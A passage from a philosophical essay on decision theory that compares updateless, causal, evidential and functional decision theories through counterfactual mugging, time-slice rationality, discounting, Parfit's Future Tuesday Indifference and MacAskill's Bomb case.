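for every function f from inputs to outputs, where M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if it implements f. It picks the best function, f*, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). This helps with coordination. Suppose that two copies of an agent, one labelled 1 and the other 2, will win a prize only if they choose different buttons. Neither copy can work out which button is better for its own label alone, but a policy can assign one button to each label.

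Dai's set-up makes it seem natural to fix the standpoint early, because a programmer writes the code before the machine meets Omega. One commenter on the post proposes that the algorithm should do what its creator would have wanted, by returning whatever the creator would have entered for that input in a giant table of best outputs. The creator would have wanted a machine that pays. Another commenter jokingly suggests calling this "pass the buck" decision theory. The joke has a point, since the programmer builds a machine that pays because he expects to gain from it. A person who has just lost a toss has no programmer, and it isn't obvious that she should reason as a programmer would.

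Rules like Meacham's and Dai's pass the self-recommendation test almost automatically, because they select the policy that is best according to a fixed set of credences. When the agent compares rules using the same credences, no rival can lead her to a policy that she ranks higher. This is true both before and after the toss, because she keeps using those credences.

### Time-slice rationality

In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden defends a view that gives no special authority to an earlier self's approval. A time-slice is a person at one moment. Hedden holds that, for judging rationality, two time-slices of one person are related in much the same way as two different people. His view combines two claims. "Synchronicity" is the claim that the attitudes an agent ought to have now don't depend directly on her attitudes at other times. "Impartiality" is the claim that her beliefs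 about her own past or future attitudes should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

One of Hedden's arguments uses puzzles about personal identity. A woman steps into a machine in New York, which scans her, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she has become one of the duplicates, both or neither. But Hedden argues that we need to know only what evidence the Los Angeles duplicate has to find out what that duplicate ought to believe.

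This is a problem for one version of cohesive decision theory. Suppose the woman loses Omega's toss just before she enters the machine, and Omega then asks the duplicate for the $100. If the duplicate is the same person, her first credences date from childhood, and she should pay. If she is a new person, her first credences already take into account that the coin landed tails, and she should refuse. It would be odd if she had to settle whether she is the same person before deciding whether to pay. Ur-priors avoid this problem because they aren't credences that anyone held in the past.

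Hedden also argues from a mild form of internalism, the view that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's own perspective. He says an agent's perspective consists of her present mental state. In an example he takes from Arntzenius, a fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, its guardians will replace her memories with false memories of the mountains when she arrives. She goes by the mountains, and on the way she is certain of it. Once she has arrived, she would have the same memories whichever way she had come, so her credence that she came by the mountains should fall to 0.5.

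On the road she would have liked her later self to bet heavily on the mountains. Hedden's view implies that the later self should ignore this. But if she had chosen a policy before the coin toss, she would also have chosen to bet as if the chances were even, since she can't tell the cases apart when the time comes. The example therefore counts against deferring to her self on the road, but not against reflecting before the toss.

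### Losing money over time

The usual argument against Hedden's position is that an agent whose attitudes don't fit together over time can lose money for certain. He gives an example with two propositions, E and H. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and of 0.75 in H given E, but if she learns E her credence in H will be only 0.65. A bookie offers her the first two of these bets today, and the last one tomorrow if she has learned E:

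| | E false | E and H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $0 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Bet 2 | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Bet 3 | not offered | −$35 | +$65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet is exactly fair by her credences at the time, so she will accept it if the bookie adds a cent. She is sure to lose $5, less a cent or two.

Hedden thinks it begs the question to call this irrational. Like Schwarz in his defence of CDT, he compares one person at different times to two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Today's agent and tomorrow's agent each do better by their own lights if they accept the bets they are offered, though both would prefer that neither had accepted. Anyone who insists that there must be a mistake assumes that time-slices of one person must coordinate in a way that two people need not.

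David Christensen had drawn the comparison with two people in a 1991 paper, *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs*. Suppose one friend thinks rain is 70% likely and another thinks it is 30% likely. For 60 cents each, a bookie can sell the first friend a bet that pays $1 if it rains and the second a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. He takes in $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains. No one would conclude that either friend is irrational, or that they are obliged to agree. Christensen saw no reason to conclude otherwise when the two credences belong to one person at different times.

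In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, Skyrms (1993) replies to sceptics like Christensen that the argument was meant to apply to a strategy, which consists of an agent's credences today together with her rule for changing them. A person who already has such a rule has a strategy that the bookie can exploit, whereas two friends have no joint strategy. This is a good reply for agents who have settled on a rule, but a defender of time-slices can still say that an agent usually predicts what she will believe tomorrow rather than choosing it today. The same disagreement arises over Omega, where the earlier self can rank policies but the later self may have only a single act to choose.

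Hedden's 2015 paper is about belief, but he extends the approach to choice elsewhere. In his thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), he argues against inferring which beliefs and preferences are rational from the losses an agent would suffer over time. In *Reasons without Persons*, he defends the time-slice view of rationality in general.

One criticism is that thinking takes time. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) argues that some norms govern processes, and that Hedden's arguments don't undermine these norms. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, so long as they derive from more basic requirements on the agent at a single time. Even if Podgorski is right, a norm of finishing a train of thought wouldn't obviously require anyone to honour a bargain she never considered.

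If Hedden is right, the self-recommendation test is much weaker. Pettigrew defends it against believers in time-slices by pointing out that some rules fail it even when the agent expects only one more problem. But the agent ranks the rules before knowing which problem it will be, and uses the rule after finding out. Someone who treats the agent at these two times as two agents can accept that they disagree without concluding that the rule is wrong.

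### Time-slices against updatelessness

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses Hedden's view to argue against updateless decision theory (UDT). His main example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Before the agent looks in the boxes, she wants to be someone who will take only one. If she can bind her later self to do this, she should, and then she doesn't need UDT to justify it. But merely intending that her later self take one box doesn't bind that self or give it a duty to comply, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

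Defenders of updatelessness may answer that the later self is choosing a policy, and that one-boxing earns the most as a policy. DiGiovanni replies that it earns the most only from the perspective of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes. The later self knows, so judging her by the earlier probabilities assumes that updatelessness is correct.

DiGiovanni also discusses Joe Carlsmith's argument about Parfit's traveller in the desert. The traveller would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay the driver after reaching the city. Carlsmith wonders why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares the traveller in the city to the traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does. She finds him safe in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless and demands that she burn $5. She is delighted that her son is alive, but she has no reason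 to burn the money. If the traveller in the city is a separate decision-maker from the traveller in the desert, he likewise has no reason to pay.

The comparison will persuade only those who already think of the later traveller in this way. The driver made a prediction only about the traveller, and a defender of UDT or FDT will say that this alone distinguishes the traveller from his mother.

DiGiovanni accepts that it might be reasonable for an agent to convince herself of updatelessness in advance. He worries that people then apply it in cases this justification doesn't cover. Some use it to support views about what to believe on finding that one exists, although no earlier self was wondering whether she would exist and could have wished to commit to a policy. Others may overestimate what their intentions achieve, and give up the money without getting the benefit of a commitment, because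 they could have decided otherwise all along.

A commenter on the essay asks whether this leaves room for a time-slice version of functional decision theory. Such an agent would take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, since she doesn't know what is in the opaque box and the prediction depends on her decision function. But she would keep her $100 when Omega asks for it, because she gives no weight to the side of the coin that she knows didn't come up. This version keeps UDT's idea that a single decision may settle what happens in several places, but drops its idea that the agent should go on caring about possibilities she has ruled out.

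We can also keep the updateless verdicts without treating them as part of decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* bases them on something like "cooperating with your past self", which may be easier to accept because many people feel some loyalty to their earlier plans. But Nesov's agent made no plan, so she would have to cooperate with what her past self would have wanted if someone had explained the game to her.

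### Whether any standpoint is neutral

Meacham says his critics beg the question when they tell the agent to use her current credences, and DiGiovanni says the same of people who tell her to use earlier ones. Both accusations seem right. Time-slice rationality doesn't settle the dispute by itself, because Meacham's second formula, which uses ur-priors, depends only on the agent's present state of mind. To rule out that formula, one must also assume that she should rank her acts by credences that incorporate all her evidence, which Meacham would deny.

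Requiring the agent to approve of a rule at every moment does not remove the need to choose when, and with what beliefs, she reflects. If approval means expecting to do well by her credences at the time, no rule passes in counterfactual mugging, because before the toss she disapproves of refusing and after it she disapproves of paying. If each rule is judged by its own standard, UDT passes at both moments, but only because its standard never changes. An agent who started out convinced that she would meet No-mega, and who judged every policy by that conviction for the rest of her life, would refuse Omega just as consistently, so her consistency is no evidence that she started with the right beliefs.

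Another idea is to trust whichever standpoint has the most information. Hedden thinks we should defer to the beliefs of anyone we consider an expert, such as a weather forecaster or our own future self. Before the toss, the agent should regard her later self as the expert on how the coin will land, and would adopt that self's opinion if she could learn it. But she doesn't want her later self to act on that opinion, because Omega's payment depends on what she would do if she held it. Her later self can therefore know more about the coin and still have a disposition that her earlier self would pay to remove.

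The standpoint with no information at all doesn't depend on accidents of anyone's life, which might make it seem the fairest. But it favours rules that evaluate policies, because an agent can choose only policies from there. It also makes her decision about Omega depend on how likely No-mega is before she has any evidence, and it is hard to see how anyone could find that out.

Some decision problems don't require a choice of standpoint. In the problems that Pettigrew's theorem covers, such as the patient's choice between two medicines, the act that maximises expected utility at the time is also the one the best policy prescribes in advance. CDT, EDT and updateless decision theory all give the same advice there, so these problems can't help anyone choose among the three.

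## Judging the agent's preferences instead

These disputes all take the agent's preferences as given and are about how she should act on them. A critic who finds the disputes hopeless might judge the preferences instead. When someone ends up in needless pain, perhaps she wanted the wrong things, and a better rule would only have helped her get them. But judging preferences is an alternative to the reflective test only if preferences can be criticized and a preference differs from a rule, and philosophers have denied both claims.

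### Hume on preferences

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, argues that no preference is contrary to reason in itself. Reason is concerned with truth and falsity. A belief can be false because it is a kind of copy of the world and may fail to match it. A passion, Hume's word for a desire or an emotion, isn't a copy of anything, so it can't fail to match the world. A man's anger doesn't represent a fact any more than his thirst or height does.

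Hume allows two cases in which we may loosely call a desire unreasonable. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit he wrongly thinks is delicious. Or the person may choose means that won't achieve his end, because he is mistaken about causes and effects. Even then the mistake is in the judgment, and the longing for the fruit stops once he learns the truth. Without such a mistake, Hume says, it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger. Nor is it contrary to reason to accept total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good.

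Decision theorists have mostly kept within similar limits. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn describes the traditional task as saying how we should act given our beliefs and desires. He considers evaluating those beliefs and desires a separate task, but also an urgent one.

If Hume is right, the reflective test is attractive because it lets us criticise people without telling them what to want. An EDT agent who would pay not to hear a predictor's announcements is finding fault with her own future choices, by her own standards. But Hume's two kinds of mistake don't cover this criticism. The one-boxer and the two-boxer can both be right about every causal fact, including that taking one box does nothing to fill it, and still choose differently. A follower of Hume who wants to say that one of them chooses badly needs a further norm about how to combine beliefs with desires,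 and it isn't obvious that reason as Hume describes it can supply one.

### Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit replies to Hume that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, so a desire can be open to rational criticism without being false. He thinks it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring, but he applies this standard sparingly. He doesn't consider people irrational for loving cold showers or hating the sound of squeaking chalk, and he admires Thomas Nagel's whimsical wish that there should be parsley on the moon. His clearest cases of irrationality concern how someone compares one pain with another.

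The most famous example is a man with what Parfit calls Future-Tuesday-Indifference. He cares equally about the quality of his experiences in all parts of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He has no false beliefs about pain, time or personal identity, and knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. Parfit says that the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, and that this is irrational.

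Suppose the operation would cause 100 units of pain on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday, and he has to book it on the Saturday before. On Saturday, he assigns a utility of 0 to the Tuesday operation and −10 to the Wednesday one, so he books Tuesday if he maximises expected utility. If he followed a rule that ignored the day of the week, he would book Wednesday. But if he had to choose a rule on Saturday for making this one booking, he would choose to maximise expected utility, so he endorses his rule on reflection even though it leads him to choose the more painful operation.

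Sharon Street's paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* raises a complication for the example. According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street pointed out that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later stages are effectively in conflict. On Tuesday morning he would postpone the operation if he could. On Saturday he can foresee this and would want a rule that prevented it, so he wouldn't endorse expected utility maximisation for the whole week. But his reflection doesn't reveal what is wrong with his preferences, because on Saturday he objects only to the coming change of mind, and the Tuesday preferences he wants to suppress are the more sensible ones.

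Another of Parfit's characters, the Within-a-Mile Altruist, gives generously to victims of a fire or flood less than a mile from his home and does nothing for victims a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares much less about the more distant people, not because he wants to limit his charity. As long as he doesn't move house, he will apply his rule with the same utilities he used to choose it, so he can approve of it for the rest of his life. Parfit still thinks his pattern of concern is irrational, because it draws an arbitrary line.

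One could test desires by reflection too. On what Parfit calls the Deliberative Theory, a desire gives someone a reason to act if he would still have it when he knew the facts and was thinking clearly. Parfit argues that irrational desires might pass this test. A defender of the theory can say that nobody with such desires is thinking clearly, but then he has to decide which desires are irrational before he can define clear thinking. He can also predict that people who think clearly will lose these desires. Parfit finds this prediction hard to assess and says that, even if it is true, a complete theory of rationality should explain what is wrong with the desires.

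A follower of Hume can answer that Parfit relies on a standard the Tuesday man doesn't accept, namely that equally bad pains call for equal concern. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* argues instead that what we appear to care about often differs from what we really care about, and that we have second-order reasons to keep to policies that stop merely apparent caring from affecting our decisions. This would help a man who really cares about his Tuesdays but has lost sight of it. But Parfit stipulates that the indifference is a bare fact, so his man may have no such underlying concern to appeal to.

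### The challenge from representation theorems

The other denial is that a rule is anything more than a set of preferences. It draws on a theorem by Leonard Savage. Suppose an agent can rank all acts, including many she will never be offered, and her ranking satisfies certain axioms. For example, it must be transitive, and her ranking of two acts must not depend on the states in which they have the same outcome. Savage proved that she then prefers one act to another exactly when it has higher expected utility, given a unique set of credences and a utility scale that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Jeffrey's theory has a similar theorem, but the ranking usually fits more than one combination of credences and utilities.

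Many economists regard an agent's credences and utilities as only a summary of how she ranks acts. On this view, saying that she maximises expected utility just means that her preferences among acts satisfy the axioms. She has no separate rule to judge, so criticising "her rule" means criticising a pattern in her preferences.

For example, someone might take $100 for sure over an even chance of $300 or nothing. Perhaps extra money matters less to her the more she has, so that $0, $100 and $300 have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.8. The gamble is then worth 0.9, less than the 1 she gets from $100, and she is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. Or perhaps the utilities are 0, 1 and 3, and she gives a probability p the weight p², as in Buchak's theory. The gamble is then worth 0.75. Her choice fits both descriptions, but the first explains it by her tastes and the second by her decision rule.

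Observing more of an agent's choices can help show whether she follows an unusual rule or has unusual preferences. Under expected utility, no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits the choices that Allais described. But a defender of expected utility can describe the outcomes more finely, and say that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing in a lottery one expected to lose. Expected utility then fits the agent's choices, and what looked like an unusual rule can be described as an unusual preference.

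### Keeping outcomes and acts apart in Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem shows that this approach leaves something out. Two people may both say that they are 99% confident in the predictor and care only about money, yet one takes one box and the other takes both. An observer has to explain their choices by assigning them beliefs and desires.

If he assumes that everyone follows EDT, he has to suppose that the two-boxer sees almost no connection between her choice and the prediction. An increase of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of the million is worth $1,000, so she must think the million is less than 0.1 percentage points more likely if she takes one box. If he assumes that everyone follows CDT, he can't explain the one-boxer's choice by her beliefs about the opaque box, because taking one box leaves her $1,000 worse off whether that box is full or empty. He has to suppose that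 she dislikes having the extra $1,000 or dislikes picking up the transparent box.

Both explanations are easy to refute. After the two-boxer has made her choice, but before she looks, we can offer her a bet that the opaque box is empty, and she will risk up to $99 to win $1. If we hand the one-boxer an envelope containing $1,000 the next day, she will keep it. CDT and EDT give the same advice about the bet and the envelope, so we can use such choices to measure what each person believes and wants without assuming that either rule is correct. The two turn out to have the same credences and the same outcome preferences. They differ only in the rule they use to get from these to an act.

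Meacham builds the same separation into his notation. CDT and EDT use the same utilities for possible worlds and differ only in the credences that weight them.

So we can still distinguish judging a rule from judging preferences, provided that "preferences" means outcome preferences and that we can find them out without presupposing the disputed rule. The second condition is harder to meet in disputes about risk. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If she maximises expected utility, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 for her. If she squares probabilities, the same indifference gives Bangkok a utility of 0.5625. There are more elaborate ways to measure her utilities, but each requires some assumption about how she treats risk. The line between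 rule and preference is therefore less clear for Buchak's theory than for CDT and EDT. It is also less clear for an agent who values following a certain rule for its own sake, because following the rule is then part of her outcomes.

### A preference that reverses as the date comes near

Even where the line is clear, it can be hard to say on which side of it a fault lies. Suppose a woman values a reward of size A, due in some number of days, at

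A / (1 + days).

She will be able to take 100 on day 10 or wait for 110 on day 11. Her valuations change as the dates approach:

| Seen from | 100 on day 10 | 110 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9.09 | 9.17 |
| Day 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Day 5 | 16.67 | 15.71 |
| Day 10 | 100.00 | 55.00 |

On day 0 she intends to wait. On day 1 she is indifferent. After that she prefers the smaller reward, and by day 10 she strongly prefers it. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, experiments suggest that people and other animals often discount the future in a way that produces such reversals. The entry's example is someone who always plans to save for retirement but, as each chance to save approaches, prefers one more trivial indulgence.

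Exponential discounting doesn't have this effect. If each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, then 110 on day 11 is worth 1.045 times as much as 100 on day 10, whatever day it is now. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn credits the economist Robert Strotz with showing in the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only kind that avoids the inconsistency.

On day 0 the woman values waiting about 0.08 more than what she will actually do. In the rule-choice problem, she therefore ranks a rule that makes her keep to her day-0 plan above one that maximises expected utility according to what she wants when she acts. CDT and EDT both fail the test in this case, as does any other rule that has her act on what she wants at the time. This is why Meacham's version of the test excludes agents whose utilities will change.

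His exclusion implies that any fault is in her preferences, and there is a good case for that. If she discounted exponentially and kept the same rule, the conflict would disappear. But we could also keep her preferences and change her rule. If she did whatever ranked best by her initial utilities, as under one version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory, she would wait for the 110. She would then be acting on day 10 on a preference she had lost on day 1. And if she had first heard of the rewards on day 2, she would take the 100 under the same rule.

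It isn't clear that her preferences change. If we describe the outcomes by date, her ranking of "100 on day 10" and "110 on day 11" reverses. If we describe them by delay, she has always valued a reward of A that is n days away at A/(1 + n), and only the current date has changed. Strotz saw himself as studying the second case, in which the agent's way of discounting stays fixed as time passes. Spohn, however, counts any change in the relative weight of different times as a change in the agent's utilities.

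Discounting can be consistent over time and still be open to criticism. Someone who multiplies by 0.9 for each day of delay values 1,000 in thirty days at about 42, so she will take 50 today instead. She would have ranked the two the same way on any earlier day, and she never has a reason of her own to want a different rule. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* calls this sort of preference near-bias. The usual illustration is a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting fifteen minutes for two. The paper remarks that the irrationality of near-bias seems hardly to need defending. If that is right, the discounter's preferences are at fault and the reflective test doesn't detect it.

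Parfit is more hesitant, and thinks it may be defensible to care less about a pain because it is further away, as long as the concern fades in proportion to the distance. He objects more strongly to an imaginary man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Unlike the exponential discounter, he will reverse his preference as soon as both ordeals are less than a year away.

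### Preferences that no utilities fit

A person can also end up with an outcome he likes less than where he started by acting on preferences that never change. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each of which gives him slightly more electric current than the last. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. At the top he would have $10 million and be in excruciating pain, and he would rather be at 0 without the money.

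The self-recommendation test can't be applied to this man, because Meacham's definition starts from a utility function and none fits his preferences. His utilities would have to rise at each of a thousand steps and still end up lower than they began. Something about his preferences has to be settled before anyone can compare rules for him.

The preferences may not be to blame. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman trace his trouble to a vague goal. He wants to avoid extreme pain, but no single step determines whether he does. Writing a good book is similar. No particular morning's work is essential, but a writer who took every morning off for that reason would never finish. On their account, his preferences are ordinary, and his mistake is to consult them one step at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such preferences are sometimes understandable, but that acting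 on them can be far from sensible.

### Ranking one's future preferences

The agent may be able to judge her own preferences without borrowing Parfit's standards. Spohn (2025), in *Reflective choice*, argues that someone who expects her beliefs or utilities to change must have a second-order assessment of how favourable the changes would be, and proposes a decision rule that uses it.

The earlier *Strategic Rationality* sets out the idea in detail. The agent considers the decision situations she may later be in, each consisting of the beliefs and desires she would have then. She ranks some as superior to others and treats some pairs as incomparable. Learning something puts her in a superior situation, while forgetting it or being brainwashed puts her in an inferior one. Changes in her tastes as she gets older may do neither.

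Spohn's main example is a dinner party in the country. He can take a cab there and back, or drive there and decide late in the evening how to get home. He knows that he will be pleasantly drunk by then and will think the risks of driving negligible. The possible plans have these utilities:

| Plan | As judged drunk | As judged sober |
|---|---|---|
| Cab both ways | −40 | −40 |
| Drive there, cab home | −30 | −30 |
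| Drive both ways | −5 | −50 |

His sober self likes the middle plan best, but he knows he won't carry it out, because once drunk he will prefer to drive. That leaves the other two plans. If he relied on his later, drunken evaluation, he would take the car, since −5 is better than −40. But he regards that evaluation as inferior, so he uses his sober one, on which the cab is better, at −40 against −50.

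The general rule depends on the kind of change:

- If she regards a change as favourable, she judges her later choices by the evaluation she will have then.
- If she regards it as unfavourable, she keeps to the evaluation she has now.
- If the positions are incomparable, she judges the later one by its own standards.

When a change is partly good and partly bad, she imagines undergoing only the good part. For example, wine may make a guest better company but also careless about risk. He should then evaluate the evening as if the wine had only made him better company.

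This differs from what economists call sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts her later acts and then picks the plan that is best by her present utilities. Spohn reads Strotz's version of it as the special case in which every change is for the worse. Suppose a man with no interest in classical music could take a course that would make him love it. By his present utilities, a lifetime of concerts is worth nothing. Under Spohn's rule, if he regards the change as an improvement, he should count the concerts at the value they will have for him afterwards.

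The advice for the woman waiting for her 110 would depend on how she sees her own impatience. If on day 0 she regards her impatience on day 10 as a lapse, she should pay a little to commit herself to waiting. If she regards it as an ordinary effect of time passing that makes her preferences neither better nor worse, she should value the rewards as she will on day 10 and leave herself free to take the 100. This seems to describe her problem better than simply blaming either the preference or the rule, since people who discount in the same way differ in whether they see it as weakness.

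But Spohn takes the ranking as given. He says that judgments of superiority express subjective assessments, not objective facts. He notes some tendencies, such as people distrusting changes forced on them from outside and welcoming those they brought about themselves, but he leaves open which rankings are correct. On Saturday the Tuesday man may rank his Tuesday self as inferior, a person too upset by pain to think straight, and Spohn's rule gives no grounds for calling that ranking mistaken. The rankings can also conflict, because on day 10 the impatient woman may regard her day-0 self as a prig. Reflective choice lets us criticize an agent's preferences as well as her rule, but only by her own standards.

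### Why ain'cha rich?

The remaining way to judge by preferences is to accept whatever people want and count how much of it they get. This is the basis of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, named after a question that Gibbard and Harper imagine CDT's critics asking. Meacham points out that both sides expect one-boxers to end up richer in Newcomb's problem. They disagree about whether this is evidence that one-boxing is rational.

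Gibbard and Harper answer, as do Lewis and Joyce, that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded." Meacham finds this answer unsatisfying. It shows that CDT's defenders can explain the one-boxers' wealth consistently, which is unsurprising, since CDT classifies the acts it forbids as irrational. It also won't persuade a defender of EDT, who thinks that an act's reliable association with a reward already in place makes it rational.

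CDT's defenders would do better with a case in which EDT's followers end up poor. Such cases are hard to construct because, as Lewis observed, if we stipulate that somebody will punish the choice EDT recommends, that choice becomes bad news and EDT stops recommending it. Arntzenius's baseball bets avoid this problem by giving the agent information before she acts. An EDT agent who is told whether she will win each bet backs the weaker team every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series, while a CDT agent can expect to gain $7.

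Meacham concludes that defenders of EDT can no longer say that its followers are generally richer. Adding up winnings across problems wouldn't settle who is richer, because the total depends on how often each problem arises and at what stakes, and no one has a neutral way to set those for problems that are mostly imaginary. EDT's followers are $979,000 ahead in one round of Newcomb's problem and $14 behind in one baseball series, so they stay ahead overall unless people face about 70,000 series for every round of Newcomb's problem. If the baseball stakes were 100,000 times higher, a single series per round would put CDT's followers ahead.

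The scorer applies one measure, such as average winnings, to everybody from outside the problem, whereas the self-recommendation test uses the agent's own credences and the rule that is on trial. The two standards sometimes agree:

| Case | Whose followers end up richer | Does the poorer rule recommend itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, prediction still to come | EDT's | No |
| Newcomb's problem, prediction made before the agent was born | EDT's | Yes |
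| Baseball bets, before the series begins | CDT's | No |

In the middle case, a CDT agent can see from the figures that the other group will be richer and still approve of her rule, because no rule she adopts now can change what is in the box. Maximin likewise passes by its own standard, even though people who use it turn down fortunes. A rule can also score well by luck. If the scorer counts actual winnings, the people who staked everything on one number and won will rank highest, though few of them could have endorsed that policy beforehand by any sensible standard.

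Meacham interprets the argument in a way that brings it closer to self-recommendation. On his reading, it counts against a rule only when the rule's ideal followers can expect in advance to end up richer by doing one thing, but then do another. His example is an EDT agent who has been sure from the beginning that her opaque box is empty. She takes both boxes and ends up poor, but she never expected one-boxing to make her rich, so her poverty doesn't count against EDT. Someone might object that, given the objective chances, she would have done better with one box. Meacham answers that if she doesn't know the chances, the objection only takes advantage of her ignorance, and if she does know them, her credences were faulty from the start.

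Scoring by results also requires judgments about preferences. In Newcomb's problem everyone wants money, so the scorer can count it. For the impatient woman, the scorer has to choose between her day-0 valuations, which make waiting for the 110 the better result, and her day-10 valuations, which make it worth barely half as much as the 100. For the Tuesday man, the scorer has to decide whether 100 units of pain count as a loss of 100, as they will feel on the day, or as nothing, as they seemed when the man booked the operation. Counting them as a loss means taking Parfit's side about which preferences deserve satisfying, while counting them as nothing means recording the operation as a success.

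## The objection that rules are valued for their own sake

People often care how they reach a decision as well as what it brings them. A chess player may want to win by her own calculation and take no pleasure in a game that a computer won for her. Someone who feels this way about her decision rule may endorse it on reflection simply because she is attached to it, and her endorsement would then be no evidence that the rule is good. The attachment might be a plain liking for the rule, a refusal to break it even when breaking it is clearly better, respect for what it stands for, or a love of consistency, and each of these needs its own answer.

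### The price of an attachment

Suppose a CDT agent will face Newcomb's problem once, with a 99% accurate predictor that has not yet examined her. She can expect to gain $979,000 by becoming a one-boxer. If remaining a follower of CDT is worth k dollars to her in itself, CDT permits her to keep the rule when k is at least 979,000.

An agent for whom k is $1,000,000 need not be confused about anything. She knows that she will probably find the opaque box empty, and she would still rather be a causal decision theorist with $1,000 than a one-boxer with a million. How strong the attachment must be depends on what she expects to meet:

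| Her rule and what she expects | Least attachment that makes her keep the rule |
|---|---|
| CDT, one Newcomb's problem, predictor 99% accurate | $979,000 |
| CDT, one Newcomb's problem, predictor 90% accurate | $799,000 |
| CDT, ten Newcomb's problems, predictors 99% accurate | $9,790,000 |
| CDT, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one Newcomb's problem, predictor 99% accurate | $979 |
| EDT, one series of Arntzenius's baseball bets | $14 |

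Few people expect to meet such predictors, so a mild fondness for CDT would be enough to make most of its followers keep it.

Attachments can also make a good rule fail. Someone who expects only ordinary bets may find it cold and calculating to maximise expected utility. If her dislike of doing so outweighs what she would gain from it, she maximises expected utility by giving up the rule. The same can happen with any rule that takes account of what its user wants, because we can always imagine a user who detests following it.

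This is awkward for Pettigrew's argument from contradiction, under which a rule fails if it forbids even one agent to use it. If the agents may include people who detest particular rules, practically every rule worth considering fails. Pettigrew's formal set-up avoids the problem by equating the utility of a rule with the utility of the option it selects, so liking or disliking the rule itself doesn't count. The self-recommendation test therefore has to exclude such attachments, much as it has to exclude mind readers who fine the users of a particular rule. It is harder to say whether there is a good reason for the exclusion, because some attachments to rules seem more respectable than a mere liking.

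### Rule worship and the Bomb case

In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart criticised utilitarians who call an act right when it follows the rules that would do the most good if people generally kept them. He asked why anyone who cares about doing good should keep such a rule when she knows that breaking it this time would do more good. Smart called keeping it anyway rule worship. The fact that the rule usually does good is no reason to keep it here, because she already knows that this case is different. A utilitarian can escape the charge by adding an exception to the rule, but if she adds one wherever breaking the rule would do more good, she ends up judging each act by its consequences.

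Critics bring a similar charge against functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if she were settling the output of her decision function wherever anyone computes it. The best-known example is in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. If she takes Left, a bomb inside it will burn her slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and left a note explaining that it put the bomb in Left because it expected her to take Right. Had it expected her to take Left, it would have put no bomb there. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that no one will ever predict her choices again.

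CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left. Suppose death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. Someone who would take Left even on seeing a bomb will meet one only if the predictor makes a mistake, so this policy has an expected cost of D × 10⁻²⁴ dollars. Someone who would take Right will almost always have to pay $100. Taking Left therefore has the lower expected cost unless D is greater than 10²⁶.

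MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each option would bring her, she should take the option with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory should respect this principle, and that a similar one would cover agents who are almost certain.

Smart's argument about exceptions works differently in Bomb. A utilitarian does more good by adding a well-chosen exception to her rule against lying. But if the agent in Bomb makes an exception for boxes that visibly contain bombs, the predictor will foresee this and she will almost certainly lose $100. A defender of FDT can therefore give a reason for refusing to make the exception. The critic objects that this reason concerns how the boxes were likely to be filled, when the agent can see how they were filled.

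Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments on MacAskill's essay, compares this complaint to that of a gambler who took a good bet, at trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favour, and lost. Demski also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. One can then judge a rule by how its users do on average under that procedure, and users who would take Left do very well.

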